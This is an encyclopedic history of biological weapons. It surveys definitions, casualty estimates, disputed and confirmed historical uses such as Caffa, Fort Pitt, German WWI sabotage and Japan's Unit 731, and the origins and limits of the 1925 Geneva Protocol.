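# Biological weapons: the record of programmes and attacks, the treaties against them, and the likelihood of future use

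## What biological weapons are and why they are classed as weapons of mass destruction

Biological weapons are living organisms that cause disease, or poisons that living organisms make, intended to do harm. The term also covers equipment for delivering them. Germany organised the first state campaign with such weapons, a sabotage effort during the First World War. Japan made the most extensive use of them, in China, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran the two largest programmes in history during the Cold War. Terrorists and lone criminals have also tried them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits their use in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling them.

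Almost all the known victims of biological weapons were Chinese people, mostly civilians, killed by Japanese forces. Governments nonetheless class biological weapons with nuclear ones, mainly because of the harm they might do.

### Agents, toxins and targets

A biological agent is a bacterium, virus or other organism that multiplies inside its host and can cause disease in people, animals or plants. A toxin is a poison that a living organism produces, such as ricin, which comes from castor beans, or botulinum toxin, which comes from a bacterium. Toxins do not multiply or pass from one victim to the next, so their effects resemble those of chemical weapons, and both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban them.

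These definitions have unclear boundaries. The World Health Organization, in *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004), counts even hydrogen cyanide as a toxin because some four hundred kinds of plants contain it. It is also unclear whether the Convention covers insects. British officials who discussed a draft in 1969 reportedly mentioned hookworms and locusts, whereas Denmark and the Netherlands suggested that the treaty did not cover insects, and its parties never explicitly settled the point. The Convention bans any agent or toxin whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification, and does not list forbidden organisms.

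Specialists distinguish infectious agents, which multiply within the person who takes them in, from contagious ones, which also spread from that person to others. Anthrax is infectious but almost never contagious, while smallpox is both. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the United States Congress, reported in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) that the agents states have usually considered for war are not contagious. The agency explained that an epidemic might spread too slowly to matter in a battle. The disease might also spread to the attacker's own army and population, which would be very hard to vaccinate in full, or reach neutral or allied countries and bring sanctions or retaliation. The agency added that a clandestine terrorist might not care about these drawbacks.

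Military planners also distinguish lethal agents from incapacitating ones, which would make soldiers ill for days or weeks but kill few of them. The distinction is less clear medically, since an illness that a fit recruit survives may kill an infant or an old person. Biological weapons can also be aimed at animals and crops. German saboteurs targeted horses and mules, and several later programmes studied diseases of livestock and staple crops, which cause hunger and economic loss.

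Biological attacks can also be classified by who carries them out and why. W. Seth Carus's *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (2015) distinguishes biological warfare by states, bioterrorism by groups with political or religious aims, and biocrime by individuals with private motives such as money or revenge. Classifying a case this way requires knowing who was responsible, but investigators may not even know that an attack occurred, because it can look like a natural outbreak. *Biological Agents*, a reference text from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), also raises this difficulty.

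### Estimates and the record

The term "weapons of mass destruction" covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which work in very different ways. Nuclear weapons kill by blast, heat and radiation, and they level cities. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons make them ill, and both leave buildings standing. The Office of Technology Assessment gave two reasons for grouping them. First, a single aircraft or missile carrying any of them could kill as many unprotected civilians as thousands of planeloads of conventional arms. Second, they arouse revulsion that guns and ordinary bombs do not. Most states have renounced them by treaty, and those that still seek them generally do so in secret. The number of deaths alone would not set them apart, since Allied incendiary raids killed up to 100,000 people in Tokyo, an example the agency itself gives.

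The claim that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale comes from scenarios. *Health Aspects of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a 1970 report by consultants to the World Health Organization, examined hypothetical attacks on cities. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an anthrax attack on a city would kill 130,000 to 460,000 people under the least deadly of three sets of conditions and 1 million to 3 million under the deadliest. It estimated that a hydrogen bomb would kill 570,000 to 1.9 million, a Hiroshima-sized bomb 23,000 to 80,000, and an air attack with the nerve agent sarin 300 to 8,000. By these estimates, biological weapons belong with nuclear weapons, while chemical weapons would kill far fewer people.

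The estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. The highest anthrax figure is more than twenty times the lowest. The agency called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary", and it assumed a nearly perfect attack on unprotected people. It also warned that the effects of biological weapons are much harder to predict than those of nuclear weapons, and that a population with warning could defend itself far more easily. Later accounts often omit these cautions. *Biological Terrorism*, a magazine article by Jennifer Fisher Wilson, reported the full range of 130,000 to 3 million deaths and described it as at least matching a hydrogen bomb, although the lower estimates do not.

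The actual death toll has been much smaller. Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare* estimates that disease agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mainly in Japan's attacks on China. Elsewhere, most known attacks killed few people or none. According to the journal publisher's summary of Carus's review, *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), people have used biological agents illicitly more often than many readers would suppose, but with relatively limited effects. Explanations for the small toll range from technical difficulty to moral taboo.

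Even the toll in China was long in doubt. As late as 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that Japan "seems to have attempted" limited attacks there, apparently with inconclusive effects. The same document projected up to 3 million deaths from one attack but contained hardly any confirmed deaths from real attacks.

### How many states had programmes

Far more states have prepared for biological warfare than have waged it. According to the open literature, twenty-three states had, probably had or possibly had a programme over the past century. The number active at any one time rose from none in 1920 to perhaps eight in 1990, fifteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Most of these programmes were small and unsophisticated, and many did not last long. The total counts the Soviet Union's enormous programme and Rhodesia's equally, though Rhodesia's technical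 staff seems to have been one scientist and possibly an assistant.

Much of that count is qualified by "probably" or "possibly" because states hid their programmes from the beginning, and some destroyed the records afterwards or still keep them classified. Even intelligence services find the information hard to collect. Governments have also accused their rivals for propaganda, and an accusation that nobody withdraws can circulate for decades. In September 1991 the *Guardian* ran a headline about eleven countries defying the ban on germ weapons, three more than the later count's highest figure for 1990.

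Analysts also disagree on what counts as a programme. Vaccine research and weapons research have much in common, especially in the early stages. One set of criteria from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute includes budgets, research, field tests, production, storage and the training of troops. A state that stopped after the research might appear on one analyst's list but not another's.

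### Grades of evidence

Claims about attacks need the same care, and four grades help to sort them. A use is confirmed when direct evidence establishes it, such as the perpetrators' own papers, laboratory findings or a verdict after a proper trial. It is probable when several independent pieces of evidence point to it and no other explanation fits as well. It is alleged when someone has claimed it but nobody has corroborated it, and refuted when good evidence contradicts it. The act and its effect need separate grades, because there may be proof that an attacker tried to spread a disease but no proof that anyone caught it.

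Carus found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never took place, including Russia's alleged use of plague against Reval, now Tallinn, in 1710. Writers have often repeated that Russian besiegers catapulted the bodies of plague victims into the Swedish-held city. Carus (2016), in *Biological Warfare in the 17th Century*, rebuts this by citing the Danish historian Karl-Erik Frandsen. Physicians and officials in Reval first detected plague on 10 August 1710, when the Russian army was still on its way. The Russians then camped outside and tried to isolate the city without besieging it. They did dump corpses into a stream that flowed into Reval, but there is no evidence that these were plague victims.

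Carus was correcting *Biological Warfare Plan in the 17th Century* (Thalassinou, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2015), which had repeated the Reval story. The article describes a real discovery, a plot to use plague to break the Ottoman siege of Candia, in Crete. It also presents the most famous story of all, the siege of Caffa, as fact.

### Caffa, 1346

In the 1340s, a Mongol army besieged Caffa, a Genoese trading port in Crimea that is now called Feodosia. According to the story, plague broke out among the besiegers, who threw their dead over the walls, and people who fled by sea took the disease to Italy. The Black Death then killed between a quarter and a third of Europe's population.

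The account of the corpses comes from a single writer, Gabriele de' Mussi, a notary in Piacenza in northern Italy. He wrote it in 1348 or early 1349, and it survives only in a copy from about 1367. He never claimed to have seen the siege, and deeds in the Piacenza archives carry his signature from 1344 through the first half of 1346. He wrote that the Mongols acted "in the hope that the intolerable stench would kill everyone inside", a motive that fits the medieval belief that foul air caused disease.

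In *Biological Warfare at the 1346 Siege of Caffa*, the microbiologist Mark Wheelis (2002) acknowledged that de' Mussi's account was probably second-hand and uncorroborated, but still judged the attack plausible. De' Mussi seemed generally reliable and could have spoken to survivors, and armies of the time had machines that could hurl corpses. Other chroniclers told similar stories, the earliest of them, according to *BW before 1914*, about the siege of Thun-l'Évêque in 1340. Wheelis also thought rats were unlikely to have crossed the open ground between the Mongol camp and the walls, which left the corpses as the better explanation for plague inside the city.

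These are arguments that the attack could have happened. *Laying the corpses to rest* (Barker, 2021) instead uses what Genoese administrators, Venetian diplomats, Byzantine chroniclers and Mamluk merchants around the Black Sea wrote at the time. They describe two sieges. In the first, which ended in February 1344, the Mongols had twelve trebuchets, the large slings that de' Mussi's story requires. No evidence of siege machines survives for the second, in 1346 and 1347, and a letter from Caffa's residents to Genoa indicates that plague reached the city only after the Mongols had left. De' Mussi seems to have combined the two sieges. The attack remains an allegation, with weaker support than it had in 2002.

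The larger claim, that the corpses brought the Black Death to Europe, is refuted. Wheelis had already noticed that plague took more than a year to travel from Crimea to Italy, though refugees would have made the voyage within a few months. Barker attributes the delay to trade embargoes between the Italian cities and the Mongols in 1346. After peace came in 1347, ships that went to the port of Tana for the grain harvest brought back infected rats and fleas. The University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* describes later research which found that Italy badly needed the grain because eruptions had cooled the climate and ruined harvests. Jean Pascal Zanders, in The Trench's *de Mussi and the Siege of Caffa*, suggests that the new work on plague may have made the weapon question moot, though writers on biological warfare still mention the siege in passing.

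### Fort Pitt, 1763

The evidence for the smallpox blankets is much better, because the men responsible wrote down what they did. In the spring of 1763 a confederation of Native American nations attacked British posts around the Great Lakes, and warriors surrounded Fort Pitt, in present-day Pittsburgh. The commander, Captain Simeon Ecuyer, reported on 16 June that smallpox had broken out in the crowded fort and that he had set up a hospital. On 24 June two Delaware leaders came to urge the garrison to leave. The officers refused and sent them away with presents. The trader William Trent recorded in *William Trent's Journal, 1763* that these included two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital, and added, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

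Trent's firm later billed the army for replacements, and its invoice gives the purpose of the originals as "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". Ecuyer certified the bill and General Thomas Gage approved payment. The historian Elizabeth Fenn, who describes these records, also shows that people of the time knew a patient's cloth could carry the disease, so the attempt is confirmed.

Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in chief, who is popularly blamed for the gift, proposed the same thing to Colonel Henry Bouquet in a letter of 7 July, nearly two weeks after it was made. No surviving document records a second attempt on Amherst's orders. Fenn thinks Amherst and the officers at the fort most likely arrived at the idea separately, and infers from this that it was less unusual in eighteenth-century warfare than historians have assumed.

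It is unclear whether the blankets infected anyone. Smallpox did strike the nations around the fort. Gershom Hicks, who escaped from captivity among them in April 1764, reported thirty or forty dead among the Mingo, as many among the Delaware, and some Shawnee. But there were other sources of infection. John M'Cullough, a fifteen-year-old captive, said that the disease took hold after a raid on sick settlers along the Juniata River. Fenn considers the timing suggestive but does not firmly blame the British for the outbreak, and other historians see no evidence that the scheme worked. The dates give some support to the doubters. Smallpox usually takes about twelve days to produce symptoms and a few more to produce a rash, so the blankets could hardly have caused a recognisable case before the second week of July, but Hicks testified that the disease had been raging "since last spring".

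## German sabotage in the First World War and the Geneva Protocol of 1925

The officers at Fort Pitt took their smallpox from hospital bedding because nobody in 1763 could identify germs or keep them in a laboratory. In 1876 the German physician Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax, and over the next two decades he, his pupils and their French rivals found the bacteria that cause glanders, cholera, plague and other diseases. Davison (2005), in *The Role of Scientific Discovery*, connects these medical advances with the first military programmes. Koch's French contemporary Louis Pasteur considered using a microbe against lice as early as 1882, and later tried to infect rabbits on his own estate.

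### Anthrax and glanders, 1915 to 1918

Armies in the First World War relied on horses and mules to move guns and supplies, and the Allies bought many of these animals abroad. Between 1915 and 1918 German agents tried to infect them with anthrax and with glanders, a disease of horses that occasionally kills people. The agents worked mostly in neutral countries, including the United States, Romania, Spain, Norway and Argentina. Much of what historians know about the sabotage comes from the work of the microbiologist Mark Wheelis and from German telegrams that British codebreakers read during the war.

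The General Staff in Berlin ran the campaign. One of its officers, Captain Rudolf Nadolny, was probably the superior of Anton Dilger, an American doctor who had grown up and qualified in Germany. Dilger returned to the United States in 1915 and set up a laboratory in a private house in the Washington area. Dockworkers paid by Germany then infected animals waiting for shipment at New York, Baltimore and Norfolk. According to *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2024), Dilger went back to Germany in January 1916 after hearing that the New York police were asking questions. The dockworkers continued infecting animals for a few more months.

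Nadolny also sent cultures to the German legation in Bucharest in mid-1915, to infect animals that Romania was selling to Russia. After Romania joined the Allies in August 1916, its police dug up anthrax and glanders cultures, along with explosives, in the legation's garden. Nikolakakis and colleagues state that the cultures arrived the day Romania entered the war, too late to be used. But if Nadolny had been supplying the legation for a year, they may have been left over from an operation already under way. The Romanian government published the find in 1917, and for years it was the only part of the campaign that most governments knew about.

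The best physical evidence comes from Norway. Baron Otto von Rosen, a Swedish officer working for Germany, planned to infect the reindeer that hauled British weapons across the far north to Russia. Norwegian authorities arrested him and expelled him three weeks later, before they knew that his luggage contained anthrax. In 1997 vials from the case turned up in a police museum in Trondheim, and scientists found fragments of the anthrax bacterium in them.

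France may also have carried out biological sabotage in 1916. Petersen (2025) mentions evidence of this in *The Polish Paradox* but does not describe it.

### Why the saboteurs chose animals

German officers had a legal argument for infecting pack animals rather than people. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade poison and poisoned weapons, and they reasoned that infecting animals damaged the enemy's transport without harming his soldiers. The argument was convenient but weak, because anthrax and glanders can both pass from animals to the people who handle them, and most of the animals were in neutral countries, whose territory another 1907 Hague convention had declared inviolable.

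Some Germans also had moral objections. In September 1916 an army medical officer named Winter proposed dropping plague bombs on English ports from Zeppelins. The chief medical officer refused, saying that after such a step "we will no longer deserve to exist as a nation". Berlin also rejected a plan to contaminate Portuguese rivers with cholera. Nikolakakis and colleagues give a practical reason for restraint as well, the fear that disease might spread back into Germany or that the Allies might retaliate.

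The restraint was incomplete. After the armistice, it emerged that the German consul in Zurich had been arranging to send cholera cultures to Italy. There is no evidence that they caused any illness.

### What the sabotage achieved

The telegrams and the cultures confirm that German agents tried to infect animals, but the number they infected is less certain. Nikolakakis and colleagues attribute the deaths of about 200 mules in 1917 and 1918 to the Argentine operation. They are less sure whether German agents caused the anthrax and glanders that killed animals on ships reaching Bordeaux from Argentina in 1916. Even the loss of 200 mules would have meant little to armies that used hundreds of thousands of animals.

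Larger claims have weaker support. A United States Army medical textbook chapter, *Historical Overview of Biological Warfare*, repeats a report that one saboteur infected 4,500 mules with glanders. Nikolakakis and colleagues trace a claim involving the same number of mules in Mesopotamia in 1917 to unreliable postwar French accounts, and find no evidence for it.

A better estimate is unlikely because the General Staff deliberately destroyed most of its papers on the programme at the end of the war. Glanders was also already widespread in Europe, according to the Army textbook, so neither saboteurs nor historians could easily tell whether a sick horse had been deliberately infected.

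### How a conference on the arms trade came to ban germ warfare

Post-war diplomats worried far more about gas, which had killed and injured huge numbers of soldiers, than about germs. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to possess chemical weapons but did not mention bacteria. In 1922 the five leading naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that banned the use of gas in war, but it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

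The League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the war, began discussing germ weapons in the same year. Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who then represented South Africa, warned that science might develop "the whole department of bacteriological attack". *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces what followed through the League's archives. A committee consulted chemists and bacteriologists and reported in 1924 that nobody had used bacteria as a weapon in the recent war, although one of these experts, the Belgian bacteriologist Jules Bordet, had mentioned the Bucharest find in his reply. The experts saw little military value in bacteria because an attacker could not confine an epidemic, but they thought future discoveries might change this.

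In May 1925 the League opened a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who led the Polish delegation, immediately asked for the same rule to cover bacteriological weapons.

Many of the chemicals that the proposed export ban would have covered also had industrial uses, and delegates could find no way to separate the two trades. Smaller countries objected that the ban would leave them without gas while neighbours with a large chemical industry could make as much as they liked. The conference therefore turned to a ban on use, which would apply to every country that signed, and borrowed the wording of the failed Washington treaty.

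The draft put to the delegates on 8 June covered only gas. Sosnkowski protested that it left out bacteriological warfare, predicting wars that might threaten "whole races with extermination". This went far beyond what the League's own experts had thought likely. Burton replied that his instructions did not mention bacteriological warfare, but that it was "so revolting and so foul" that all civilised nations must condemn it. He accepted the Polish amendment, nobody opposed it, and the first delegations signed the Protocol on 17 June. The arms-trade convention that the conference had met to write never came into force, according to *Geneva Protocol*, a treaty summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

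It is less clear why Poland cared so much. The country had suffered more than 400,000 cases of typhus between 1916 and 1923, and influenza had killed Sosnkowski's ten-year-old daughter. Poland also shared a long border with the Soviet Union, which did not attend the conference. In 1924 Polish newspapers had reported that Soviet laboratories were preparing bombs filled with plague and cholera.

The historian Andrzej Krajewski has suggested that Polish intelligence on Soviet experiments persuaded the Americans. Zanders thinks this would explain a lot but has found no document showing what the Poles knew or what they told Burton. He has also examined a later claim that the Bolsheviks deliberately spread typhus in Poland during the war of 1919 to 1921, and finds it hard to support. Armies, refugees and ruined hospitals are enough to explain the epidemic.

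### What the Protocol forbids and what it leaves open

The Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties accept the existing prohibition on using poisonous gases in war and extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". They are bound only "as between themselves". The Protocol came into force on 8 February 1928 and had 147 parties in June 2025.

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons, so a state could research, manufacture and stockpile them without breaking it. It provided for no inspections or penalties. The Biological Weapons Convention later banned possession.

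The words "as between themselves" also made the Protocol a contract among its members. Zanders (2025) explains that a party therefore owed nothing to a state that had not joined, or to a colony or a rebel movement, and that if one party broke the agreement, its victim was free to respond with the same weapons. Many governments stated these limits in formal reservations when they joined, and some also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy's allies used such weapons. The Protocol was, in effect, a promise not to use these weapons first, and *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) also describes it that way.

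Most of these reservations have since gone, because the later treaties on biological and chemical weapons bind each member whatever others do. Most lawyers now regard the Protocol as customary international law, which binds even states that never joined.

Two of the original signatories took decades to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Japan ratified it in 1970, and the United States, whose delegation had started the discussion, in 1975.

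### The record since 1925

Japan had signed but not yet ratified the Protocol when it used biological weapons in China, so it was not bound by the treaty itself. Zanders can therefore write that no party ever broke the agreement with biological weapons. He contrasts this with chemical weapons, which Italy used in Abyssinia in the 1930s and Iraq used against Iran in the 1980s.

Poland was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but Petersen found that its underground army attacked the German occupiers with poisons and bacteria from 1940. In March 1941 the resistance commander Stefan Rowecki reported 1,784 cases of disease and 149 deaths among the occupiers, and 680 horses infected with glanders. These are the resistance's own figures for chemical and biological attacks combined, and nobody seems to have checked them against German medical records. The reports went to the Polish government-in-exile,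 which regarded the underground as part of its armed forces, and Petersen concludes that Poland broke the Protocol. Poland could not claim to be replying in kind, because Germany had not attacked it with such weapons.

Sosnkowski was one of the men who received Rowecki's reports. He ordered more biological attacks at least once, when he feared that Germany was about to invade Britain. Petersen, who lost twenty relatives in Poland during the war, considers the German occupation and its mass murder strong mitigating circumstances.

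*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a centenary review, concludes that the Protocol was "at best" a "qualified success". Signatories have mostly kept to its spirit, but it had no means of verification or enforcement and did not stop Italy or Japan. The review also questions how much credit the treaty deserves for the general absence of large biological attacks, since states may have held back because they feared retaliation, lacked the technology or found the weapons too unpredictable.

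The Protocol probably does not explain why Nazi Germany never mounted a major biological attack, although Germany had ratified it in 1929. The review attributes Hitler's restraint with chemical and biological weapons to fear of retaliation or to logistical problems, and he broke so many other treaties that he is unlikely to have worried about this one.

Zanders gives the Protocol more credit, for reasons less tied to any single war. Once governments had announced that they would not use these weapons first, they found it increasingly hard to justify spending money on them, which made it easier to agree the treaties that banned possession. The United Nations also relied on the Protocol in setting up its 1987 procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. These benefits are easier to document than any attack the Protocol prevented.

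### Suspicion and the first European programmes

When the First World War ended, no major power had a formal biological weapons programme, apart from what remained of the German effort. The Geneva Protocol left states free to prepare such weapons, and by 1940 several major powers had programmes. Most had started them because they suspected another country of doing the same.

France was among the first countries to begin research, because it feared that Germany was secretly preparing for bacteriological war. The work started in the early 1920s under the chemist Auguste Trillat, faded later in the decade and revived in the 1930s. A 1939 project to breed Colorado beetles, which destroy potato crops, ended with the German invasion.

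Poland's military intelligence service started a small programme of its own in the 1920s. Petersen traces it to reports of research abroad, including one from the Polish military attaché in France, and to a questionnaire that the League sent out in 1923 for an expert inquiry meant to warn the public. In April 1924, a year before Sosnkowski's speech in Geneva, Polish staff officers included biological sabotage in a plan for war with Germany.

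Some of the best surviving documentation of the Polish programme was assembled for a show trial that Poland's Stalinist government planned in the 1950s and then cancelled. It is therefore poor evidence for the worst accusation, that Polish scientists experimented on condemned communist prisoners, which remains unproven.

Historians disagree about when the Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme. The centenary review gives 1925, when Yakov Fishman took charge of a new military chemical agency, and Petersen gives 1928. British and German intelligence reported offensive research at a fort near Leningrad in the early 1920s, but such reports were part of the climate of suspicion. Zanders could not establish whether newspaper stories about a Soviet "bacillus bomb" came from British intelligence or from Russians who wanted to frighten the West.

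Britain began later, in October 1936, when Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, secured a committee on the subject after intelligence reports that Germany was developing bacteriological weapons. The committee's work was defensive until war broke out in 1939. In 1940 the government opened a biology department at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station in Wiltshire. Scientists there prepared to attack German livestock with anthrax if Germany used biological weapons first, a form of retaliation the Protocol allowed. Britain never carried out the plan, but its anthrax tests left the Scottish island of Gruinard unsafe until 1990. The German programme turned out to be small and divided among several institutions, and it never matched the British one.

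Suspicion also led some governments to cooperate. Poland and Japan both regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy and had shared intelligence about it for years. In 1936 their officers and scientists met in Warsaw to exchange information on biological weapons research.

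## Japan's biological warfare in China, 1932 to 1945

Japanese army doctors had been experimenting on prisoners for more than two years when Japanese officers met their Polish counterparts in Warsaw in 1936. Japan later dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities. Historians now agree on most of what the Japanese army did, but their estimates of how many people it killed differ by a factor of ten or more.

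### Ishii Shiro and his units

The programme began with lobbying by Ishii Shiro, an army doctor and microbiologist who had spent two years studying research facilities in America and Europe. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty and argued that governments would not have banned biological weapons unless the weapons had real potential. His superiors agreed, and in 1932 the army set up a laboratory for him at its medical school in Tokyo.

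Ishii also wanted a place to experiment on people, and he could do this out of sight in Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan had just set up in occupied north-eastern China. In the autumn of 1933 a secret unit began human experiments in the village of Beiyinhe, about 100 kilometres south of Harbin. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, describes this as a feasibility study to find out whether such experiments were possible and would give useful results. About ten doctors took part, all under false names, with a staff of about a hundred.

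The army made the arrangement permanent in 1936 by creating what became known as Unit 731, officially the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria. A second unit, later called Unit 100, worked on diseases of horses and other livestock. The War Ministry's journal for May 1936 records that Emperor Hirohito approved both units. The entry mentions only epidemic prevention, so it does not show what he knew about weapons.

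Unit 731's permanent base at Pingfan, outside Harbin, was ready in the autumn of 1939. By then university researchers had largely replaced the army doctors. The first group, eight men from Kyoto Imperial University, had arrived in the spring of 1938. Professors in Tokyo and Kyoto also did contract research in their own laboratories. The army opened sister units in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou in 1938 and 1939, and in Singapore in 1942. At the end of 1939 the network employed 10,045 people, nearly half of them in Tokyo and Pingfan.

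### Experiments on prisoners

The victims included Chinese resistance fighters and Soviet citizens whom the Japanese military police had arrested. Doctors infected them, followed the course of the illness and cut some of them open while they were still alive. According to *Cultural context in medical ethics*, Ishii told new staff that their work was "completely opposite" to a doctor's duty to cure disease.

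The most reliable count of the dead comes from the tissue specimens that the doctors kept. Tsuneishi combined a list of specimens that a Unit 731 pathologist took to Japan in July 1943 with an American report of 1947, and counted 850 people. Plague accounted for 246 of them, cholera for 135 and epidemic haemorrhagic fever for 101. He treats all 850 as deaths from experiments, but 66 of the plague cases came from an epidemic in the city now called Changchun, and some of these may have been ordinary patients. However, the total leaves out prisoners who died in open-air weapons tests and everyone who died in the last two years of the war.

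Most specialists accept a figure of about 3,000 deaths at Pingfan. It comes from Kawashima Kiyoshi, a former head of one of the unit's divisions, who told a Soviet court that about 600 prisoners had died each year. The estimate is plausible when compared with the specimen list, but it rests on one officer's testimony and does not cover the sister units.

Some other accounts of the experiments do not match the specimen list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japan* describes slightly fewer than 1,000 autopsies, most of them on people exposed to airborne anthrax, but anthrax accounts for only 36 of the 850 on Tsuneishi's list.

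### The attacks of 1939 to 1941

Tsuneishi regards most of Japan's attacks as field trials. The first took place in August 1939, near the end of a border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan, on the edge of Mongolia. Japanese troops put typhoid and other bacteria into a river that supplied the Soviet army. Few Soviet soldiers seem to have fallen ill, but a Japanese soldier who spilled some of the contaminated water on himself died of typhoid. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* suggests that the results encouraged the Japanese army to set up more units, although the units in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou already existed.

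The best-documented attack was on Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai. On the morning of 27 October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas, grain and strips of cotton on the centre of the city. The first victim died on 30 October. The authorities sealed off the affected streets on 2 November, and the next day doctors identified the disease as plague. By then 37 people had died. The quarantine slowed the outbreak, which ended on 2 December with the deaths of the last two patients.

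Death counts vary even for Ningbo alone. Two local researchers traced 106 dead and published their names in 1994. *Historical reconstruction of the community response, and related epidemiology* (2016) reported 74 deaths among 78 cases, and the same research later found 112 deaths among 165 cases.

On 28 November, a month after the attack on Ningbo, three Japanese planes dropped small granules on Jinhua, another city in Zhejiang province. People there kept some of the granules, which nobody in Ningbo had done, and a local hospital examined them and reported bacteria that looked like those of plague. According to a Chinese Health Ministry document, no outbreak followed. Tsuneishi thinks officials had probably warned the townspeople to stay indoors.

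In the autumn of 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked Changde, in the inland province of Hunan. Chen Wengui, a Chinese plague specialist, investigated the plague outbreak that followed and traced it to material dropped from the aircraft, partly because the area had no history of the disease. Tsuneishi puts the casualties in single figures and attributes the low number to lessons the Chinese had learned the year before.

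A few writers have questioned whether these attacks happened. Zhou's 2020 study of the Ningbo outbreak, *1940 年宁波鼠疫“敌机散毒”考*, answers a historian who had called the plague attacks a later "construction". Zhou compared Ningbo newspapers from 1940 and Chinese health reports with what Japanese prisoners told the Soviets, and also used the journal of the Japanese staff officer Imoto Kumao and the papers of Kaneko Junichi, a Unit 731 doctor. Chinese health officials and Japanese officers could not have coordinated their accounts in 1940, so the agreement between them is strong evidence that the attacks happened. Unlike the Health Ministry document, Zhou also counts an outbreak at Jinhua.

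*731 ブタイ ニ ヨル サイキンセン ト センジ・センゴ イガク*, a Japanese study of Unit 731's doctors, draws on the dissertations that Kaneko and his colleague Takahashi Masahiko submitted after the war. It concludes that the army spread infected fleas in more than ten parts of China between 1940 and 1942 and that many people died. This evidence confirms the attacks but does not settle the number of deaths.

### The campaign of 1942 and its military results

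In April 1942 American bombers raided Japan and flew on towards airfields in eastern China. The Japanese army then launched an offensive through Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces, partly to destroy those airfields. Ishii's men spread disease, mainly cholera, in the battle zone on a far larger scale than before.

Japanese troops then moved into the areas their own side had contaminated. A Japanese medic captured by American forces in late 1944 told interrogators that more than 10,000 soldiers had quickly fallen ill, mostly with cholera but also with dysentery and plague. He had seen statistics at the Nanjing unit's headquarters showing more than 1,700 deaths, and he believed the true number was considerably higher.

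These figures depend on one captured medic's memory of a document, and the soldiers could have caught some of these diseases naturally. Tsuneishi accepts the figures and writes that all the campaign's victims were Japanese soldiers. That claim is too sweeping, because the medic described only his own army's losses, and Chinese civilians lived in the same districts.

In February 1941 Ishii reported to the Kwantung Army's medical chief that starting an epidemic was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". According to Tsuneishi, the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after the losses of 1942. Unit 731 went on developing new ones until the war ended.

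The attacks failed by the army's own standards. At Ningbo the army risked heavy bombers on a low-level flight to kill about a hundred civilians, which Tsuneishi calls a military failure. The disease was severe enough to alarm people at once, and the quarantine worked. By the time of later attacks, people knew what to expect. The epidemics forced Chinese officials to close streets and divert scarce doctors, but there is no sign that they decided any battle.

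### How many people died

China officially puts the number of people killed there by Japan's biological weapons at more than 300,000, a figure repeated in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists estimates tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps 200,000. Frischknecht estimates several tens of thousands for all biological warfare in the twentieth century. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* gives a range from tens to hundreds of thousands, but combines deaths with other casualties.

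Studies of individual attacks give much smaller numbers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used records of Japan's attacks to help estimate future risks. In these records, a series of attacks on towns caused a mean of 330 casualties each, and one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. They warn that such data are sparse and sometimes controversial.

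At 330 casualties per attack, Japan would have needed about 900 attacks to kill 300,000 people, even if every casualty had died. The doctors' dissertations confirm attacks with fleas in more than ten areas. The Federation of American Scientists refers to attacks on hundreds of communities, but the evidence for most of these is much thinner. Ten regional outbreaks as deadly as the one in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's records would also account for 300,000 deaths. The highest estimates therefore depend mainly on large epidemics, whose causes are hardest to establish.

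The mean of 330 is uncertain. It is three times the death toll at Ningbo, which Tsuneishi calls the most lethal attack in the series on Chinese cities. The mean may include many people who survived, or attacks whose tolls he would not accept.

Casualty estimates differ most widely for Changde. Tsuneishi counts fewer than ten casualties, while an opinion article in China Daily gives more than 10,400 deaths and dates the start of the outbreak to October 1940, a year before the attack Tsuneishi describes. The figures may differ partly because they cover different areas and periods. A doctor in the city would have counted patients in the weeks after the attack. A much larger total would have to include deaths over a wider area and in later years, since plague can persist among rats and infect people again.

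Japan also destroyed much of the evidence. Hitoshi Tanizaki, a former medic at Unit 731's branch in Hailar, near the Soviet border, recalled in a 2016 interview that the branch burned all its buildings during the retreat. Chinese records were incomplete too, because many villages had no doctor to identify a disease or register a death. Testimony collected decades later can fill some of these gaps, but witnesses who remember an epidemic may not know how it began.

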